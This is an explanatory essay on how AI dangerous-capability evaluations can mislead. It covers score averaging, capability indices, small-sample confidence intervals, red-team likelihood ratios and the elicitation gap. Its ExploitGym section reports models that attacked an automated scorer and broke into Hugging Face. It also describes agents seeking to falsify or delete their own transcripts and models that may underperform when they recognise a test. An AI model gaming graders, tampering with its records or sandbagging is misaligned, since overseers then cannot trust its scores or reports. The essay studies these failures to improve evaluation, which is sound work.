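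In both tests, the researchers could look up the right answer afterwards. Developers have no list of right answers for AI models, so they cannot calculate for what share of release decisions a cyber score is enough. They can still ask whether another model could plausibly get the same score and need different treatment.

### Same score, different answers

AI models can have the same score while getting different questions right. Singh collected published results for quantised models, which store their weights with fewer bits so that they run on cheaper hardware. Developers often release these models with an assurance that quality has hardly changed. Singh made 1,707 question-by-question comparisons, each between a quantised model and its original on one task. Accuracy was identical in 145 of them. Among those 145, the median share of questions that had changed between right and wrong was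 7.2 percent, and only 17 comparisons had no such changes. In the most extreme case, the quantised model got wrong 34 of 198 questions that the original had answered correctly, and got right 34 others that the original had missed.

Singh warns against treating these figures as typical of quantisation. Most of the comparisons involve models from about 2023 that members of the public compressed and someone chose to submit to a leaderboard, and the rest come from one vendor. The tasks also came from ordinary benchmarks in subjects such as maths and general knowledge, where it seldom matters which questions a model gets right, but it matters much more when a task tests for the step that attackers lack. A developer that clears a new model because it scores no higher than an older, safe one would not notice if the new model failed some easy tasks that the older one passed, but passed that one for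 the first time.

Two models from different developers can differ more systematically. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) introduced BenchHub, a collection of questions from 54 benchmarks, labelled by subject and skill. The researchers tested 15 open-weight models and compared them in pairs. In 29.5 percent of pairs, the model that did better on Science did worse on Art & Sports. Among pairs whose overall accuracy was within 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. For each of these pairs, the researchers also averaged the sizes of the gaps in individual categories. The median of these averages was 4.7 points across subjects and 5.0 across skills. The overall gap was smaller because a model's advantage in one category offset its weakness in another.

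A language model assigned BenchHub's labels and got the subject right about 87 percent of the time on a validation set, so some questions are in the wrong category. But the original benchmarks' names are a worse guide to a question's subject. By BenchHub's labels, 65.1 percent of the English questions were outside the subjects their benchmark advertised.

Sometimes an average combines tests that reward opposite behaviour. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied eight benchmarks of what models tend to do, such as refusing requests and answering truthfully. HarmBench rewards a model for refusing harmful requests, while OR-Bench-Hard rewards it for answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard. Averaging the two scores would give 50 percent both to a model that refused everything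 and to one that refused nothing.

### The ExploitGym episode

A score also leaves out how the model got it. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while being tested on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley. OpenAI called the break-in an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the evaluation.

If a model cheats to get a correct answer and nobody notices, the grader records the same pass as for an honest solution. Jingxuan He, one of ExploitGym's developers, told Bloomberg that they had built in a way to detect cheating (Doan and Anderson, *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*). He also said that models had cheated on ExploitGym before, but only inside the test environment. METR's standard rule is to record cheating as a fail, but this loses information too, because the model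 gets zero on a task during which it broke into a real company. A percentage score would not show that the cheating had moved outside the test environment either.

The first press reports described models searching for the test answers. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining transcripts and running experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the attack seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the automatic scorer worked, rather than at stealing answers. The investigators needed the transcripts to tell these aims apart, and the difference matters because guarding the answers more closely would do little to stop a model from attacking the scorer.

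### The case for a single number

There is a serious case for using a single score, because a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when their subjects seem unrelated. If dangerous skills follow the same pattern, two models with the same overall score will seldom need different treatment. A profile of twenty scores would then mostly repeat the same information, with each score noisier than the overall one.

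Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, built its Epoch Capabilities Index on this regularity. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that every AI model m has a single hidden ability, and that its score on benchmark b follows

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ is the same logistic function that METR uses for its time horizon. C_m is the model's capability and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty. When the two are equal, the predicted score is 50 percent. The slope α_b determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases, so a benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard has a steep slope. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

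The researchers had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, less than a fifth of the possible combinations. The method can still compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. This is very useful when benchmarks become too easy within a year or two and evaluators replace them. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

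One number per model fits the data well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for 81 percent of the variation in scores on average, partly because the program had estimated the number from those same scores. But it also accounted for 85 percent of the variation in METR's time horizons (on a logarithmic scale), which were not part of the benchmark data. Individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62 percent. Pooling many tests also makes a fault in any one of them less important.

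Item response theory, which Jin and colleagues used for their biology and chemistry questions, applies the same idea to single questions. In the version that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues fitted, the chance that model m gets question j right is

P(correct) = σ(a_j(θ_m − b_j))

Here θ_m is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and the discrimination a_j measures how sharply the question separates models just above that difficulty from models just below it. A question is most informative about a model that has an even chance of answering it correctly. If every model answers it correctly, it can't be used to tell them apart. Choosing each question based on the model's previous answers made it possible to estimate its full score on several benchmarks from about ten questions, at 1 to 3 percent of the usual cost. A developer could therefore repeat the test many times during training.

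A single score is also harder to manipulate after the results are in. If a developer has promised to act when one published score reaches a certain value, outsiders can check whether it kept the promise. With twenty results, the developer can emphasise the reassuring ones.

### What remains after general capability

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examined how much this one dimension misses. It used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that capture the most variation between models. The first component captured about half of the variation, and all its weights were positive, as one would expect from general capability. The second was small and only borderline significant. Models that scored high on it were good at agent tasks but weak at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all Claude models from Anthropic,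 hence the name "Claudiness". Epoch found the remaining components consistent with noise.

The pattern has two possible explanations, which Epoch calls "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on all sorts of tasks, so a developer that improves it raises scores on all of them. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but scores rise together because developers work on all of them at once. Epoch considers the Claude component weak evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents and this did not make its models exceptional at advanced maths.

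How well a general index tracks dangerous capabilities depends on which explanation is right. If it is the deep one, a rising index would be a fair sign that a model is getting better at biology or hacking. Under the contingent explanation, a developer could train a model heavily on one dangerous skill without moving the index much. Epoch itself cautions that a highly specialised model may have a low index even if it is very capable in its own field.

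The share of variation that one factor explains doesn't show whether the rest is mostly noise or includes other traits that matter. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that one factor explained 47 percent of the variation across their safety benchmarks. This is close to Epoch's "about half", although the two analyses used different methods, so the percentages are not strictly comparable. But a one-factor model fitted the safety data badly, and three factors explained 77 percent of the variation: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles requests whose harm depends on context.

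The correlation is also strongest where it is least useful for a release decision. Much of it comes from comparing weak models with strong ones, and it is clear without a sophisticated index that GPT-5 is more capable than GPT-4. A developer is more likely to compare two models of similar overall strength, such as BenchHub's near-equal pairs, where differences between skills make up more of what remains to be learned.

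### Do equal steps mean equal gains?

Epoch describes its scale as linear, so a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes this. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a rise from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability under the logistic curve, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Those distances come from the curve, which Epoch chose because it is conventional. Other curves can fit the scores just as well but would put different distances between the same models.

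According to the essay, changing the curve would make little difference to the overall picture, since the models' index values and their ranks have a correlation of about 0.97. Its more serious objection is that Epoch assumes a curve of the same shape for every benchmark, allowing only its position and steepness to vary. People design benchmarks to separate the models of their time, and many of those from 2024 onwards test the multi-step reasoning at which newer models excel. The essay calculates that these benchmarks have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones. It suggests that this change in the tests may account for part of the index's faster rise since 2024, though the evidence is far from conclusive. Without the assumption of a common shape, one can use the data to rank the models roughly but not to determine how far apart they are.

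The same problem is more obvious with time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours is more than double that of Opus 4.5. If every minute represented the same amount of capability, this one update would be a bigger advance than all the progress in AI up to Opus 4.5.

This objection doesn't affect every decision. Whether a model is above or below a threshold depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the answer. Distances matter when a developer describes a model as comfortably below a threshold, or predicts from past progress when the next model will reach it. Those claims need equal units, or at least a reason to think that the units near the threshold are about the same size as those further down.

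### Keeping more of the evidence

One remedy is to report a separate score for each skill. Epoch now publishes indices for maths, software engineering and cybersecurity alongside its general one, and the cyber index includes benchmarks that the general index leaves out. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) presents ADeLe, a method that rates how much each task demands of 18 abilities and then estimates how high a demand a model can meet on each. These 18 scores do not depend on which other models the researchers tested, whereas Epoch's scores can shift slightly when Epoch adds new models to the data.

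A profile helps only if it includes the skill the decision depends on. Models A and B in the invented example could have identical profiles if "cybersecurity" were a single entry. To tell them apart, the developer has to decide beforehand which step limits attackers and report that step separately. It also has to write enough tasks to test that step, since two tasks provide very little evidence.

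Publishing item-level data, the results for each question or task, lets readers build whatever profile they need and exposes faults that a total hides. While collecting published results, Singh found leaderboard comparisons in which the original model and the compressed one had answered different questions. In their summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report 41 pairs of models that a 40-question test could not separate by ability. Across the full set of about 5,000 questions, the two models in a pair disagreed on a median of 1,052. Item-level data can also show that a model fails easy questions while passing hard ones, which is a reason to look more closely even if its total is ordinary.

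Few developers publish such data, at least for compressed models. Singh examined 16 sources that claimed a compressed model was as good as the original. None released results for each question on the tasks behind the claim, and none had stated in advance how large a difference it would consider negligible. Singh proposes a reporting standard in five lines:

1. Declare the largest difference that counts as negligible.
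2. Test whether the real difference is smaller than that, comparing the two models on the same questions.
3. Report how many answers changed, alongside the change in accuracy.
4. Give the number of questions used and the number the test required.
5. Release the result for every question.

The last line is harder to follow for dangerous capabilities, because publishing the tasks could spread hazardous knowledge and put the answers into later models' training data. A developer could avoid most of this risk by numbering the tasks, describing in general terms which skill each one tests, and publishing only the passes and fails. That would be enough to distinguish model B from model A in the invented example.

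Passes and fails still don't show how a model reached its result, so someone has to read the transcripts, which can be expensive. METR's investigation took the six days at OpenAI and, by METR's estimate, about $400,000 worth of access to AI models, which it received for free. The investigators also found that agents had looked for ways to falsify or delete their own transcripts, so evaluators need to keep the records where the models they are testing can't change or delete them. An evaluator with less time and money could start with the tasks that test the limiting step, and read the failures as well as the successes. A model may have failed one of these tasks because it had no idea what to do, or because it wrote a working exploit and then submitted the answer in the wrong format.

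## How much can a small sample or a clean result prove?

Even if evaluators keep every transcript and mark every attempt correctly, their score is still uncertain because they have seen only a few of the attempts the model could make. Unlike the error from a broken tool or a badly chosen task, this random error shrinks with more attempts, and evaluators can estimate its size from the results.

### Three successes in ten attempts

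In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on its 32-step simulated intrusion into a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model.

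It is tempting to conclude that the success rate doubled from 30 to 60 percent. The exact binomial interval, also called the Clopper-Pearson interval, shows how much luck could have contributed. It assumes that the attempts are independent and that each succeeds with the same unknown probability p. The chance of exactly i successes in n attempts is then

P(i) = C(n, i) × p^i × (1 − p)^(n − i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i attempts succeed. An evaluator who has seen k successes excludes the values of p that would make such a result very unlikely. The lower limit of a 95% interval is the p at which k or more successes would have a probability of only 2.5 percent. The upper limit is the p at which k or fewer successes would have that probability.

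For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 7 to 65 percent, and for 6 in 10, from about 26 to 88 percent. If a developer had decided beforehand that a true success rate of 50 percent would indicate a dangerous capability, neither result would settle whether the model had reached it.

Two intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so it is better to test the difference directly. If both versions truly succeeded 45 percent of the time, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes in about 26 percent of cases. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 30 and 60 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. AISI had other grounds for calling the newer version stronger, since it reported that this version was also the first model to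 complete the industrial control simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts.

Ten or so attempts are enough to tell two models apart when the gap between their success rates is large. Late in 2026 AISI tested three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network with no planted route in. Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. The exact confidence interval for 12 successes in 12 runs is 74 to 100 percent. Three failed runs by Sol would have been enough to separate it from GPT-6.2 Astra, because if the two models were equally good, all three failures in fifteen runs would fall to Sol only once in 455 times.

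The interval covers only random error. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a misconfigured router that let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. Every run had this advantage, so the lower limit of 74 percent applies to the misconfigured network and may be too high for the one AISI meant to build. AISI could probably have afforded more runs, since the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 and 42 runs would have cost about $7,000, but more runs would not have corrected this error.

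### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, urged evaluators to report a standard error with every score, at a time when few did. For passes and fails with an observed success rate s, the formula is

standard error = √(s(1 − s) / n)

and the 95% interval is s plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent results roughly follows a bell curve. Miller recommended it for evaluations with a large number of questions.

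With ten attempts, the bell curve is a poor approximation. The Decoder reported an earlier AISI result of 2 successes in 10 for GPT-5.5 on the 32-step range. The formula gives an interval of minus 5 to 45 percent, while the exact interval is 2.5 to 56 percent. For 0 successes in 10, the formula gives a standard error of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that ten failures prove the model can never succeed. This error matters because rule-outs often rely on scores close to zero.

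Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true success rate. They simulated tens of thousands of evaluations, with true rates spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. With 100 questions, the nominal 95 percent intervals contained the true rate 92.5 percent of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Bootstrapping, which estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the same results, was also unreliable.

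For independent questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the Wilson interval, which works well in small samples, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating all success rates as equally likely. They consider the exact interval unnecessarily wide. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval runs from 11 to 60 percent and the exact interval from 7 to 65 percent. An evaluator who wants to rule out a capability may prefer the more cautious exact interval, but will need more attempts to reach a given upper limit. With thousands of independent questions, the choice of interval hardly matters.

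### Zero successes

A clean result needs only one limit, since the lower one is zero. If the true rate of the dangerous behaviour is p, then n independent attempts all come out clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the upper limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article on what to conclude when no patient in a trial has had a side effect.

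After ten clean attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The rule of three would give 30 percent, because it is only a rough approximation for so few attempts. With 520 clean attempts the upper limit is 0.57 percent, or one in 174, and with 2,100 it is 0.14 percent. To halve the limit, an evaluator has to double the number of attempts.

### Related tasks count for less

These calculations treat every attempt as new information. But evaluators often write a few templates and vary the details, or draw several tasks from the same piece of software. A model that fails one version will probably fail the others too. The standard correction is the design effect,

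design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of tasks in each related group, or cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. Dividing the number of tasks by the design effect gives the number of independent tasks that would be about as informative. If ρ is 0, every task counts in full. If ρ is 1, each cluster counts as one task.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school maths problems made from templates. A small maths model's score on 100 problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when ten problems came from each of ten templates. The usual 95% intervals were about equally wide in both cases, so with ten templates they contained the true score only about half the time. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74, which gives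 a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74, or about 7.7, so the hundred problems gave about as much information as thirteen independent ones.

The correction may be much smaller for other tests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, Qiu found that 40 tasks from two projects gave about as much information as 26 drawn at random. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found a standard error three times as large once he accounted for some questions sharing a passage. The Python library *evalci* (2026) makes his corrections easy to apply, but Bowyer and colleagues found that even corrected intervals were too narrow when there were few clusters.

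Ten attempts on one cyber range are an extreme case because they all belong to a single cluster. AISI's intervals describe how often Mythos Preview succeeds on that network. A thousand more attempts would narrow the intervals without showing how the model would do on a different network. No statistical method can estimate the variation between sources when all the results come from one source. Developers often have earlier models' results on a wider set of tasks, and Qiu suggests using those to estimate it.

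A published figure can be hard to use when it is unclear what counts as one trial. For Claude 2 in 2023, Anthropic reported 4 harmful cases among 328 prompts, but it had sampled five responses to each prompt. The exact confidence interval for the share of prompts is 0.3 to 3.1 percent. Users receive individual responses, though, and nobody can calculate the share of responses that were harmful because Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 were.

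### What a clean result does to the odds

An upper limit of 0.57 percent does not mean there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is lower. The probability that a model is dangerous also depends on how probable that was before the test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a result should change that probability. Kaur analyses sets of prompts meant to draw harmful output from a model, but the same arithmetic applies to any pass-fail test.

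A model that produces harmful output on 1 in 1,000 prompts has a 59.4 percent chance (0.999^520) of passing a test of 520 independent prompts without a harmful response. The evaluator would need 2,995 prompts to hold that chance below 5 percent.

A less harmful model would usually pass as well, and the evidence lies in the difference between the two. Let p₁ be the harm rate of an unacceptable model and p₀ the rate of an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

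Λ = P(clean if unacceptable) / P(clean if acceptable) = [(1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀)]^n

Multiplying the prior odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the odds after the test, so a Λ of 1 would mean that the test had provided no evidence. In most of the examples, Kaur sets p₀ at half of p₁, because developers often claim to have halved a harm. If p₁ is 1 in 1,000 and p₀ is 1 in 2,000, a clean result on 520 prompts gives a Λ of 0.77, which would lower a 50 percent probability that the model is unacceptable to about 44 percent. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the same result would lower the same 50 percent to about 7 percent.

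| Harm rate of the unacceptable model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts | Prompts needed to hold that chance below 5% | Prompts needed for a clean result to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The cut in the odds that is needed depends on how much harm each of the two kinds of error does, and Kaur also gives a rule for this. The largest of the eight public test suites in the paper has 2,100 prompts. Tests of that size are adequate for harms that occur once in a hundred prompts but nearly useless for harms that occur once in ten thousand. If no more than 100,000 independent prompts can be run, a clean result cannot halve the odds when the harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons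 risk is that rare, since those rates are mostly unmeasured.

Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the harm rate of one. With 520 prompts per model, an evaluator has a 22.6 percent chance of detecting a drop in the harm rate from 1 to 0.5 percent. Raising that chance to 80 percent takes about 3,700 prompts per model. Running both models on the same prompts makes the comparison more precise, because prompts that are hard for one model are usually hard for the other. In one of Miller's examples, a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores reduced the variance of the difference by a third.

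The analysis above measures danger by how often something happens. An evaluator may instead want to know whether a model can do a task under some form of elicitation. One success that others can reproduce is nearly conclusive evidence that it can. A clean result, with no successes, barely changes the odds if even a capable model would seldom succeed with the prompts in the test.

### Why the test needs a positive control

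For rare harms it may be better to look for a sharper test than to add more prompts. In Kaur's more general version of the formula, q₁ is the procedure's sensitivity, the probability that it draws out the dangerous behaviour if the model is unacceptable, and q₀ is the same probability if the model is acceptable, or one minus the specificity. After n independent trials without a success,

Λ = [(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]^n

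Suppose a skilled red team would succeed against 90 percent of unacceptable models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails once, the likelihood ratio Λ is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the model is unacceptable fall to a ninth of what they were. A fixed set of prompts would need about 4,400 clean responses to match that at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. Now suppose a second team also succeeds against 90 percent of unacceptable models, but against 85 percent of acceptable ones, perhaps because it counts ordinary textbook chemistry as dangerous. One failure by this team lowers the odds by only a third, and five failures in a row are weaker evidence than one failure by the first team. If the two rates were equal, a failure would not change the odds. An attack success rate alone is not enough to distinguish these cases, because it leaves out q₀, the team's success rate against acceptable models.

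Kaur chose these percentages for illustration, and nobody has measured them for a published procedure. The calculation also has to count independent trials rather than messages. A red-teamer who sends a hundred messages, each building on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial has to start over without using anything learned from the first.

To measure q₁, evaluators need a positive control, a model known to have the capability. They run the whole procedure on it and record how often they detect the capability. Without this step, a clean result could mean either that the model is harmless or that the red team missed the capability. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

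A positive control has its own random error. If the red team detects the capability in 9 of 10 trials on the reference model, the exact interval for q₁ runs from about 56 to nearly 100 percent. If q₁ is at the lower end and q₀ is still 10 percent, one failure against the new model would halve the odds instead of cutting them to a ninth. Measuring q₀ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable, though an upper limit on q₀ is enough for a cautious calculation. The measured q₁ also applies to the new model only if that model responds to the procedure as the reference model does. If the new model deliberately underperforms when it recognises a test, its true q₁ is lower than the measured one, and further trials will not reveal that.

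Kaur proposes a reporting template of 22 entries for each category of harm. A developer would state the procedure, what counts as one trial, the exact numbers of trials and harmful results, the number of responses per prompt, the correlation within clusters and the upper limit on the rate. It would also give q₁, with the control it used, q₀, the likelihood ratio and the strongest claim these numbers support. If it suspects that a harm is too rare for any feasible test, it would say so and name the other evidence it relies on. Developers already have most of these numbers after a test. Yet in a preliminary review of nine developer reports from 2023 to 2025, Kaur found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials.

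### Testing for absence

*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML) treats ruling out a capability as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator sets a threshold success rate in advance and assumes the model is at or above it unless the results would be too unlikely if that were true. With a threshold of 10 percent and a 5 percent risk of wrongly clearing a model, 29 attempts without a success are enough, because a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time would fail all 29 with a probability of 0.9^29, or 4.7 percent.

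A test that requires no successes in 29 attempts can easily fail a harmless model. A model with a true success rate of 1 percent, far below the threshold, still has a 25 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Allowing one success reduces the chance of failing that model to about 8 percent, but the test then needs 46 attempts to keep the same protection against missing a dangerous model.

Sequential testing also saves attempts, because the evaluator can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each attempt, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between two success rates, say 10 percent and 1 percent. A failure multiplies the ratio by 0.9/0.99, or about 0.91, and a success multiplies it by 10. If the evaluator accepts about a 5 percent risk of each kind of error, testing ends when the ratio falls to 1/19 (capability absent) or rises to 19 (capability present). If the model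 never succeeds, testing ends after 31 attempts, while a fixed-length test with both risks below 5 percent needs 61. If the model succeeds once during testing, the evaluator needs at least 57 attempts to conclude that the capability is absent.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40 percent on average when the capability is truly absent. The evaluator has to fix the stopping rule beforehand. Someone who keeps checking an ordinary confidence interval and stops the first time it looks reassuring will wrongly clear models more often than the stated 5 percent.

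Testing for many capabilities creates a similar problem. Suppose a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5 percent risk of missing a capability that the model has. If the model has all 20 capabilities, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted 5 percent risk by the number of tests. At a threshold of 10 percent, each capability then needs 57 clean attempts instead of 29. Methods of this type need no assumption about how the tests depend on each other, as *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) explains.

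The Simes correction, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive, uses all the results together and can support a conclusion with less evidence. It is valid if the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways, according to *Simultaneous Control of All False Discovery Proportions in Large-Scale Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (2016). But it may show that at least one capability in a group is absent without showing which, and a developer needs to know which one to decide what safeguards it can leave off.

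Some decisions need no correction for the number of tests. Suppose a developer releases a model without safeguards only if it is cleared on all 20 dangerous capabilities, and each test misses its capability at most 5 percent of the time. A model with one of these capabilities would have to pass the test for it, so the risk of wrongly releasing that model is at most 5 percent. False alarms do accumulate, however. If each test wrongly flags a harmless model 5 percent of the time, 20 independent tests will produce at least one false alarm 64 percent of the time.

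Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluations and found that several widely cited ones had too few trials to support the accompanying claims that models lacked a capability. The models may still have lacked those capabilities.

### Millions of uses

A behaviour too rare to appear in a test can still occur many times once a model has millions of users. If it occurs at a rate p in each of N independent uses, the expected number of occurrences is Np, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^N. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a model has a 99.5 percent chance of passing a test of 520 prompts, but the behaviour would occur about ten times in a million uses. Even at a rate of 1 in a million, there is a 63 percent chance that it occurs at least once in a million uses. After 520 clean trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.57 percent, which would mean about 5,700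 occurrences in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one expected occurrence in a million uses would take about three million clean trials.

This extrapolation assumes that real prompts resemble test prompts, but they seldom do. Most people never ask a chatbot about pathogens, so the relevant number of uses may be far smaller than the total. But attackers choose their prompts, try again after a refusal and share whatever works, so their success rate may be far higher than the rate in the test. Without an assumption about how test prompts relate to real use, a clean test result puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use.

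Kaur compared two public sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as much as they resembled the queries. This shows how much the tests differ from ordinary use, but not how much they differ from real attacks, of which no large public collection seems to exist.

### Averages and guarantees

The theoretical paper *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) shows that evaluators can certify a model's average performance without knowing anything about how the model works, as long as they draw the test cases at random from the distribution they care about. To estimate the average to within ε, they need a number of tests proportional to 1/ε².

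Evaluators who care about m different environments, such as m kinds of company network, may need m times as many tests as they would for one. They can use far fewer if the environments overlap, because one set of tests, suitably weighted, can serve them all. The number of tests then depends mainly on how much the environments overlap and grows only with the logarithm of m. Both results assume that the evaluators know what the environments are.

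A clean result on a sample of inputs doesn't guarantee that a model never does something, or that it does it on at most a few inputs. Suppose that the possible inputs are all strings of 40 zeros and ones, about 1.1 trillion of them, and that the dangerous behaviour appears only on a block of 1,000 consecutive strings at an unknown place. A million tests have at most a 0.09 percent chance of hitting the block. Choosing each test based on earlier answers doesn't help, because until a test hits the block, every answer is the same as a harmless model's. The model need not be complicated, since a very simple program can check whether an input lies between two numbers.

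Evaluators can avoid this limit if they know enough about the model's structure. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which compute whether a chosen set of input bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so 20 random tests would miss a wrong one only about once in a million times. Wu and colleagues proved the general limit for Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates. They expect a similar limit for language models but have not proved it.

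## Why can a test understate what a model can do?

More attempts don't correct every error. If a model fails a thousand times with badly chosen tools, the evaluators know precisely how it performs with those tools, but not how it would perform with better ones. Such errors usually make a model look less capable than it is, so they produce false negatives in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

### Success proves more than failure

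A model that breaks into a server during a test clearly has the skill to do so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the skill, or it may have needed a different prompt, better software or some extra training. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) concluded that tests establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound, because nobody has a principled way to tell when a test has drawn out everything the model can do. They considered this a fundamental limit that more thorough testing cannot overcome.

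In symbols, let E be all the ways that anyone could prompt, equip and train the model, and let T be the ways that the evaluators tried. Since T is only part of E,

best score in T ≤ best score in E

The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a model gets on a test and the highest score it could get. Evaluators can raise the measured score with more work, but they never observe the highest possible score, so they can't tell how much of the gap remains.

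To assess misuse, evaluators may only need the best score that attackers could reach with some set of methods A. If the evaluators' own methods, T, include everything in A, their best score is at least as high as the attackers', and a low score is reassuring. Barnett and Thiergart accept this exception in principle. Evaluators can fine-tune a model and use versions without safety training, which most attackers can't do unless they get the weights. But Barnett and Thiergart thought that evaluators in 2024 were very likely to miss important threats, and doubted that any would match a state agency. The exception also doesn't cover a model that pursues its own goals, since it might use abilities that no human tester brought out.

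A test score is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model's successes are genuine. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which asks models to turn known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that the score may be inflated because Astra had probably seen some of the historical flaws in training. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then remembered a different one and used that.

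Developers now largely accept the 2024 argument. OpenAI calls its Astra results a lower bound and says that prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs and different scaffolds could bring out more capability. Since 2024, developers have begun measuring some of the causes separately, so part of the gap now has a known size.

### Refusals

OpenAI publishes Astra's scores on the four biology tests for High capability both as marked and with refusals counted as correct. The indicative threshold is the score OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability.

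| Test | Score as marked | Refusals counted as correct | Indicative threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 55.8% | 63.1% | 31% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 41.4% | 45.4% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 63.3% | 90.0% | 80% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 48.4% | 63.5% | 36.4% |

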